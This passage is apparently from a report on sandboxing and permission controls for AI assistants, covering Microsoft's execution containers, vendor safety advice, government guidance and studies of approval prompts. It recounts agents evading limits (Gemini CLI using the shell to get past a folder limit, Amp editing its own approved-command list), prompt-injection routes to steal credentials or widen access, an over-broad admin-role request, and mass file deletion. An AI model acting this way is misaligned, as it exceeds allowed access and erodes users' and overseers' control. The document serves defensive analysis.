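The assistant might find that the new page doesn't load in a test and conclude that the quickest fix is to edit the server's configuration. Microsoft points out that this may be a sensible step toward finishing the task even though the developer never meant to allow it. If the assistant has all the rights of a developer who can edit that configuration, the edit succeeds and may break the live site. The container blocks the edit, whether it comes from the model, a script the model wrote or a plugin.

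Container limits enforced by the operating system are an improvement on rules inside the assistant. Gemini CLI, for example, used the shell to get around its file tool's folder limit. If the file tool and the shell run in the same container, the operating system applies the same limit to both.

The example also has gaps. Configuration files often contain passwords, and an attacker could use an injected instruction to steal them if the assistant has read access and the container can reach an address where the attacker can receive them. Many websites also publish changes automatically once they are in the shared code, so the assistant could take down such a site by editing the pages it was supposed to edit.

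### Who writes the policy

The developer of the assistant's software normally sets the limits. Companies will also be able to set them through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, but Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* in October that this was still coming "soon". The person whose files are at stake generally doesn't set limits, though a product can let them choose which folder the assistant can use.

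Microsoft reasons that an agent "cannot be its own security authority." Code in the container can't loosen the limits because it doesn't have permission to change them. Even if it rewrites every file it has access to, it still gets an error when it tries to open anything else. Persuading the model that it needs more access doesn't loosen the limits either, because the operating system enforces them regardless of the model's output.

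How far this holds depends on what the developer puts in the container. MXC can confine just the code a model writes, that code and the tools, or the whole assistant. If only the code is inside, the software that runs the assistant keeps the user's full rights and prepares the request for every new container. If the developer lets the model suggest the folders for that request, an injected instruction could give the next container access to more folders without breaking out of the current one. An injected instruction could also loosen the limits if the developer saved them in a file that the assistant can edit, as Sourcegraph did with Amp's list of approved commands.

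Developers also have to find limits that don't stop the assistant from working. A build command may read hundreds of files that its developer has never thought about. MXC has a "permissive" mode for this, which allows everything and records each action that the limits would have blocked. The developer can run typical tasks, check the record and allow whatever the assistant needed. A "learning" mode keeps the limits in force and records what they block.

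Permissive mode gives no protection while it is on. Spcnet.it warns that a similar setting, called audit, effectively turns the sandbox off, so developers should use it only with code they trust. The recordings, like those Huang and colleagues made for TClone, cover only the tasks someone thought to try. A developer who dislikes complaints about blocked actions may also be tempted to allow far more than the recordings suggest.

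According to Millward, when a limit blocks an action, an assistant that supports it can explain the problem, look for a permitted alternative, or ask the user or an administrator for more access. This makes the containers more practical, but it also makes the user's approval a weak point again, since an assistant that has read a malicious file could give a convincing reason for its request.

### Clipboard, logs and escape

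Session isolation gives stronger separation than process isolation. Programs in the same session share one clipboard, and people regularly copy passwords and bank details to it. An assistant in its own session has a separate clipboard. It also can't capture the user's screen, type into the user's windows or show a fake login box on the user's desktop. With process isolation, the assistant remains in the user's session, and these protections depend on the limits the developer sets.

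The type of isolation also affects what the logs record. Windows normally logs an action under the account that performed it, so if an assistant running under the user's account deletes a file, the entry looks the same as if the user had deleted it. Session isolation solves this by giving the assistant its own identity, either local or from Entra, Microsoft's account service for organizations. Microsoft says Windows attributes all activity in such a container to that identity.

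Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* explains that Windows can tag the processes and tokens of assistants that run in the user's session. It says Entra "will help" distinguish their actions from a person's, so that feature was apparently unfinished. An investigator could use the tag, or the name of a separate agent account, to establish that the assistant deleted a file. Neither would show whether the request to delete it came from the user or from a stranger's email.

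The two types also differ in what a malicious program can access if it breaks out. A program that escapes process isolation still runs under the user's account, so it can presumably access all the user's files. A program that gets past the limits on a separate session still has only the agent account's rights, and would need another flaw to open the rest of the user's profile. Neither type would help much against a flaw in the Windows kernel, which both share with the user's own programs.

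| | Agent workspace | MXC process isolation | MXC session isolation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account | A separate agent account | The user's | A separate account |
| Access to the user's files | Six folders, with consent | Whatever the developer allows | Whatever the developer or company allows |
| Clipboard and screen | Separate from the user's | Shared unless the limits prevent it | Separate from the user's |
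| Name in the logs | The agent account's | The user's, though Windows can add a tag | The agent's |
| Likely reach after an escape | Still a separate account | All the user's files | Still a separate account |
| Status in late 2026 | Apparently still a preview | Released | Released |

InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) reported in June that Microsoft had warned developers in its documentation not to treat MXC containers as security boundaries yet. Some of the limits were too permissive, and the filter on outgoing connections didn't work. Without that filter, a container could keep an assistant from deleting files elsewhere on the disk, but an attacker might still obtain any file the assistant could read.

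By November, Microsoft's *Windows news you can use* (2026) was describing MXC as an "OS-enforced boundary" around an agent's work. It is unclear whether Microsoft means a formal security boundary, which would commit it to fixing any way across. Its servicing criteria include boundaries between users and between applications, so that commitment would probably cover a flaw in the Windows features MXC relies on. It might not cover a flaw in how MXC translates a developer's limits into those features. Because Microsoft changed its wording on Administrator protection, developers would do well to check what it means by "boundary" here before relying on the term.

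### What has shipped

Process isolation works on Windows 11, macOS and Linux. CodeReport Global's *Microsoft MXC 1.0* (2026) notes that on Windows 11, Microsoft supports it only from version 24H2 onward. Session isolation works only on Windows 11. In June, Microsoft said the first version would support only sessions without an interactive desktop, but by October Antipov was describing an assistant with its own desktop, suited to work in application windows. Microsoft has also released WSL containers, which run Linux tools on Windows PCs.

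Micro-VMs, the strongest planned option, are still experimental. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine that starts quickly and uses few resources, so each risky job can have its own. Like the virtual machine in Cowork, it has its own kernel behind a hypervisor. Microsoft justifies the work by citing research in which language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. This is a good reason to want micro-VMs soon, because the types of isolation already released are the most exposed to that trend.

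Developers who want a virtual machine now have other choices. Spcnet.it lists Windows Sandbox, the disposable virtual machine that Wiesen considered for Codex, among the containers MXC can use. Organizations can also rent Windows 365 for Agents, which runs the assistant on a separate PC in Microsoft's cloud. An attacker who took over that PC would not be on the user's own machine, but any files the assistant had received would be on the cloud PC.

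The agent workspace has developed more slowly. Microsoft still described it as a preview in June 2026, and there is no sign of a general release since. Session isolation gives developers much the same separation in a finished product, so it may become more important than the workspace, which came first.

Microsoft says that Codex, GitHub Copilot, OpenClaw, Replit, LM Studio, Unsloth AI and Nvidia's OpenShell already support MXC. Claude Code, Manus and Perplexity are among those due to add support. GitHub released local sandboxes for Copilot on the same day as MXC. They can be used from the command line, in the Copilot app and in the Visual Studio Code editor.

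OpenClaw was an early test of Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC). According to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*, the project's creator contacted Microsoft informally, and the two then worked on a Windows app for OpenClaw. Microsoft says OpenClaw's gateway can run with MXC's protection on Windows. This could protect the gateway and its credentials, which OpenClaw's usual Docker sandbox leaves outside.

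An assistant that supports MXC may not always use it. Antipov notes that a product may use only some of the available types of isolation. Codex also has its own Windows sandboxes, and OpenClaw leaves sandboxing off by default. Users therefore still have to check whether the protection is on, which parts of the assistant it covers and what the limits allow.

### Files the user did share

Neither feature can distinguish a change the user wanted from a mistake in the same file. In one of Microsoft's demonstrations, Replit builds a program that cleans up a folder the user has selected. A container can keep that program out of every other folder on the PC. But if the program mistakes old photographs for clutter, it can delete them, because it needs permission to delete files in the selected folder. An assistant in the agent workspace could make the same mistake in the Pictures folder after the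 user has given consent.

The limits also don't control what an assistant does with information it is allowed to read. An agent account can't open the user's SSH keys, but if it has access to Documents, a prompt injection could get it to send a contract from that folder to a stranger. A list of permitted network addresses would make this harder but would not stop every attempt, since PromptArmor's attack on Cowork went through a permitted address.

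According to CodeReport Global, a container can restrict which online services a program contacts, but it can't determine whether the account used there should have permission to change anything. The user or developer has to limit the assistant's rights in each online account separately.

CodeReport Global recommends giving a container a disposable workspace instead of the user's whole folder. For the website, this could be a copy of the code, with a person checking the changes before accepting them, as with TClone. Windows snapshots are another safeguard, because deleting them requires administrator rights, which neither an agent account nor a container gives an assistant.

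## What vendors advise, and what the system enforces

Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI publish advice on using their assistants safely. Some of it describes limits that the operating system or the assistant's software enforces. The rest depends on the user, who may have to close a banking app before the assistant takes a screenshot, or notice that it has opened the wrong folder. Anthropic and OpenAI say almost nothing about which kind of account to use, but authorities in China and Singapore have told people not to run OpenClaw with administrator rights.

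### Microsoft's limit on an assistant's rights

On its page introducing the agent workspace, Microsoft lists six principles for agents, its word for assistants that act on a user's behalf. Windows must be able to contain agents, because attackers can compromise them like any other software. Agents must keep logs, and Windows should be able to verify their actions with a record that reveals tampering. Users should be able to review a multi-step plan, approve it and watch the agent carry it out.

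Under the fourth principle, an assistant should follow least privilege, and nobody may give it permissions beyond those of the user who started it, "including administrative rights." Microsoft adds that the assistant's permissions should be specific and limited in time.

When a standard user starts the assistant, the rule clearly forbids administrator rights. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives an example of what can go wrong without such a rule. The Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cybersecurity agency, wrote this guidance with five partner agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. In the example, an organization lets an update agent change files across company devices. An insider who doesn't belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its own permissions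 allow it.

Under Microsoft's rule, an agent working for that insider could not have deleted the logs. It also could not have installed the patch, so someone in IT would have had to start the installation.

The rule that an assistant's rights shouldn't exceed its user's permits much more when the user is an administrator. If an administrator asks the assistant to replace a broken printer driver, the assistant could have full administrator rights under this rule. Least privilege would also allow those rights, because the job requires them, but they should end with the job. If the same person asks the assistant to sort a downloads folder, the rule still permits administrator rights, but least privilege doesn't, because sorting files there doesn't require them.

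Microsoft also doesn't specify which of an administrator's two tokens sets the limit. An administrator works with ordinary rights until they approve a prompt, so the rights of "the initiating user" could include everything they could approve or only the rights they are using at the time. This doesn't matter in the agent workspace, where the assistant gets a standard account no matter who starts it. But if an administrator starts some other assistant from an elevated terminal, it inherits full rights and arguably still complies with the limit.

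Microsoft's rule limits an assistant to what its user may do. This does little against prompt injection, because the assistant keeps all of the user's rights even while it reads a stranger's email. Willison and Bista's rule would reduce its rights to those of whoever wrote the text it is reading.

Microsoft's fifth principle is that administrators and Windows' system account should have no special access to another user's assistant. On a family PC, for example, a parent with an administrator account shouldn't be able to take over a teenager's assistant. That seems hard to guarantee, since elevated programs can already read other users' files.

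### Anthropic's advice for Cowork

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* explains that the possible damage depends almost entirely on what Claude can read and what it is allowed to do. A prompt injection works only if Claude reads something an attacker wrote and can take an action that harms the user. An attacker can therefore do much less through an assistant that reads strangers' email but can only summarize it in a chat window than through one that can also send replies.

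Anthropic advises users to give Claude a dedicated working folder, back up important files, and be cautious about sharing financial documents, passwords and personal records. It also recommends verified extensions from its directory, because local connectors run with the same permissions as any other program the user starts.

Anthropic tells people to watch for unexpected patterns, such as Claude opening files they never mentioned, and does not expect them to check every command. This advice is realistic for office workers, who mostly can't read shell commands, but it may not help much with fast mistakes. When Claude Code mishandled Windows junctions in September 2026, it deleted 48,000 files in under two minutes.

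Claude might run a scheduled task when nobody is watching. Anthropic suggests starting with summaries and other low-risk work, avoiding sensitive files, and checking the results after each run.

Cowork asks for permission before permanently deleting files, but Anthropic warns that this doesn't apply to computer use, so Claude could delete files through an approved file manager without asking. Anthropic trains Claude to avoid this but acknowledges that Claude may sometimes do it.

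Some advice on computer use is so broad that few people will follow it. Anthropic strongly advises against using the feature for legal documents, medical information, or apps that contain other people's personal information. Taken literally, the last item covers nearly every mail program, calendar and address book. Anthropic also tells users they remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including sending messages and making purchases.

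### OpenAI's advice for computer use

OpenAI's *Computer Use* recommends giving the assistant one app or one clearly defined job at a time. It advises users to close sensitive apps that the job doesn't need, and to stay at the computer when the job involves payments, passwords or security settings. It also advises them to stop the assistant if it starts working in the wrong window.

The assistant needs permission to use each app, and users can choose "Always allow" for apps they trust. OpenAI's *Using your computer and browser* explains where to review and remove always-allowed apps.

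OpenAI also blocks its computer-use feature from operating terminal apps or Codex itself, because the feature could use them to get around Codex's security policies. The feature can't authenticate as an administrator or approve the computer's security and privacy prompts either, so a person must decide whether to elevate privileges, even if Windows' secure desktop is turned off. OpenAI doesn't say whether that person should normally work from an administrator account.

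OpenAI wrote these rules for the Mac version and brought computer use to Windows in May 2026. The Tech Outlook's *OpenAI rolls out Windows support for Codex’s Computer Use* reports that the Windows version moves the pointer on the desktop the person is using, so the person can't do other work there at the same time. This makes the assistant easy to watch, although some people will presumably walk away while it works. On recent Macs, Claude can work in background windows while the user does something else, which is more convenient but makes mistakes easier to miss.

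For connectors, OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes settings that can require confirmation for higher-risk actions, such as sending a message. The "Allow all actions" setting removes these confirmations, and OpenAI warns that it carries elevated risk. The standard settings for a whole account or workplace don't include this option, but it may be available for a single app.

OpenAI's *Elevated Risk labels* acknowledges that some network features carry risks, especially prompt injection, that the industry has not yet fully addressed. "Elevated" here means higher and does not refer to administrator rights.

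OpenAI warns that full access significantly increases the risk of data loss, but neither of its computer-use guides mentions backups. Readers could reasonably conclude from this warning that they should make a backup first, though it would help to tell them.

### What governments advise about accounts

The clearest advice on administrator accounts concerns OpenClaw. In March 2026, China's computer emergency response center and the Cyber Security Association of China advised ordinary users not to run it with administrator or superuser privileges (CGTN, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers* describes a separate Chinese advisory that prohibits enabling administrator accounts when deploying OpenClaw. It also prohibits turning off log auditing and installing skills that require passwords.

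Singapore's regulator, IMDA, gave similar advice that May. Its *Case Study* (2026) recommends running OpenClaw under the least-privileged account that can do the work, and avoiding roles such as root, domain administrator or cloud account owner. IMDA considers many of the study's principles, including least privilege, to apply broadly to other assistants.

On May 1, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) announced the six-agency guidance, which is written for organizations. It recommends giving each agent its own identity, with only the permissions its approved tasks require, and preventing agents from changing their own privileges. For privileged actions, it recommends that the organization issue credentials only when the agent needs them. The guidance doesn't discuss standard and administrator accounts on a personal computer.

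Those rules would keep an assistant from approving its own promotion to administrator. They would also keep it from rewriting its list of permitted commands, which Sourcegraph's Amp did without any change to its account.

The agencies advise organizations to use such systems only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) gave individuals much the same advice after ABC News reported on an assistant booking gym classes. It had reserved classes further ahead than the gym allowed and removed another customer from a waiting list, and it could not undo the removal. A standard account on the user's computer would not have prevented this, because the assistant made the changes in the gym's system.

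### Who enforces each instruction

In the table, "system" means the operating system enforces the limit, and "app" means the assistant's own software does. "User" means the instruction depends on the person following it. The last column contains only advice, which whoever sets up the assistant has to put into practice.

| Instruction | Windows agent workspace | Claude Cowork | ChatGPT and Codex | Government advice |
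|---|---|---|---|---|
| Account type | Separate standard account (system) | No advice | No advice on the user's account, but computer use can't authenticate as an administrator (app) | Avoid administrator accounts (China and Singapore, for OpenClaw) |
| Shared folders | Six folders, with consent (system) | A dedicated folder (user chooses, app enforces) | Commands change files only in the workspace by default (system) | Share only what the task needs |
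| Sensitive data | Access only in authorized contexts (partly system) | Limit access to it (user) | Close sensitive apps (user) | Keep it away from the assistant |
| Backups | No advice | Keep backups (user) | No advice for computer use | Make actions reversible |
| Risky actions | Consent to folder access (system), review plans (app) | Approve permanent deletions, except in computer use (app) | Approve exceptions to the sandbox (app) | A person approves high-impact actions |
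| Connectors | Consent before use (system) | Choose verified extensions (user) | Approve some higher-risk actions (app) | Use trusted components |
| Logs | Tamper-evident record (a goal for the system) | Event export for companies (app) | Codex activity logs (app) | The assistant can't change them |

The agent workspace has the most system enforcement, but it is off by default and apparently still a preview. Codex's workspace limit is also strong while its sandbox is on. Full access removes that limit, so protection depends much more on users following the advice to be careful.

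Of the three vendors' safety pages, only Anthropic's recommends backups. The omission is surprising because an earlier snapshot was the only protection that would have helped in all four main deletion accidents. A backup requirement would also be fairly easy to enforce, since an assistant could refuse to reorganize a folder until it had checked that a recent copy existed somewhere it couldn't change.

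Logs need similar protection. IMDA notes that OpenClaw by default writes its logs to a temporary folder, which the computer clears when it restarts. Moving them to a permanent folder preserves them, but an assistant running under the account that owns the folder could still erase them. Storing them under a different account would prevent that, as long as the assistant had no administrator rights.

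IMDA also recommends testing whether the limits work by asking the assistant to do something it shouldn't be able to do. A user could put a harmless file outside the connected folder and ask the assistant to read it. To test approvals, IMDA suggests asking OpenClaw to "clean up the folder" and checking that it shows a preview and waits before deleting anything. A home user could do this in a few minutes with copies of unimportant files.

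### Where the advice differs

Microsoft and Apple recommend standard accounts for everyday work, whatever software people use. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety pages don't repeat this advice. The companies may leave it out because a standard account wouldn't protect the user's own documents, which are what most people worry about. A standard account would also complicate installation, since Cowork requires an administrator's approval, as does Codex's stronger Windows sandbox.

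These are weak reasons to say nothing. Someone can approve the installation once with an administrator's password and then use the assistant from a standard account, which would make it easier to recover from a destructive command.

The authorities also disagree with the vendors about where assistants should run. China and Singapore advise against installing OpenClaw on a person's main computer, but Anthropic and OpenAI build assistants to run there, with more protection than OpenClaw has by default. China's guidance accepts virtual machines and containers as alternatives to a separate device, while Singapore's IMDA warns that both may need further safeguards to isolate OpenClaw well enough. IMDA's explanation, that containers share the host's kernel, doesn't apply to virtual machines.

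The largest disagreement is about how much a person should approve. Microsoft says it aims to have users approve every request for their data and every action an assistant takes, but Windows also lets them choose "Allow Always" for their folders. Anthropic tells people not to expect to check each command. The six agencies want human approval for actions that could do serious damage or are hard to reverse. They also say the system's designers or operators, not the AI, should decide which actions need approval.

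### How well people review requests

In August 2026, Anthropic announced that fewer Claude Code users would have to approve individual actions. The announcement, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), reports that users approved 97% of permission requests, close to the 93% in the vendor report that Parkinson and colleagues cite. Most of the commands were probably safe, so a careful reviewer might also have approved nearly all of them.

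Users were much less likely to approve when Claude presented a plan for the work. They rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people will engage with a request when they understand it and have an opinion about it. Many presumably rejected a plan because they disliked the approach, not because they thought it was dangerous, so the figure is weak evidence that reviewing plans prevents accidents. A sensible plan, such as "Delete the temporary files" for tidying the Davidovs' desktop, can also go wrong later.

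Many Claude Code users had also chosen to see fewer approval requests. By June 2026, almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules let any Python or Node program run, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed.

Anthropic paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers to find out whether people notice a bad command. The testers did coding work in a test environment and knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran even if the tester approved it.

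Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the dangerous command. About 17% rejected it early in a session, but about 5% did after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated check, called auto mode, blocked 937 of the same commands (89%) and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The automated check blocked 800 commands that people approved, while people caught six that it missed. Both missed another 110. Requiring human approval as well would therefore have raised the share caught by less than one percentage point.

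The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own computers, with their own files at risk, so the 13.6% is probably too low for some real situations. But the testers were professionals doing coding work, and an office worker might find a dangerous shell command even harder to recognize. The study also used clearly dangerous commands, whereas a real mistake may look like a sensible next step.

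Anthropic was evaluating its own product, and its comparison omits how often the automated check blocked harmless commands. That matters because a check that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% is good evidence against relying on a long series of approval requests, however well or badly the automated check performs.

Anthropic also examined real Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June. It had a model grade the harm in each session and how clearly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to ordinary ones. Users also chose their own modes, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work.

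### Designs that ask less often

Anthropic responded by making auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans from August 14. In October it announced the same change for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Before each action, a model called a classifier judges whether the action is safe or risky, checking for anything irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval.

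The classifier can also catch requests for too much authority. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information. Claude tried to assign a cloud role with full administrative control, and auto mode stopped it. A person might easily have approved this, because a cloud role's name doesn't always make clear what the role allows.

OpenAI also wants fewer interruptions. Its *Running Codex safely* describes letting Codex do low-risk everyday work without pausing, while higher-risk actions stop for review. OpenAI relies more on the sandbox for this, since only requests to exceed the sandbox's limits go to the user or another model.

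Both approaches depend partly on a model's judgment, which is in some tension with the six agencies' advice that the AI shouldn't decide when a person has to approve something. In auto mode, Claude may try another route after a block instead of asking. However, Anthropic's engineers wrote the classifier's rules, and it is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service. The agencies recommend having a second agent check tasks against policy, but they seem to rule out using that check instead of a person for high-impact actions. Anthropic agrees at least in part, since it still recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

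An automated check can misjudge a command. In Anthropic's experiment, the classifier missed about one clearly dangerous command in nine. An operating-system limit doesn't depend on that judgment, but it blocks only certain actions. Without administrator rights, a missed command could not install a driver, but it could still delete the user's documents.

Anthropic's figures don't cover elevation prompts. These appear less often than an assistant's own requests and look different, so people may read them more carefully. But someone who has approved 50 requests in an afternoon might also click Yes when Windows shows an elevation prompt. On a standard account, that person would first need an administrator's password. If the administrator is someone else, they can ask why the assistant needs administrator access.
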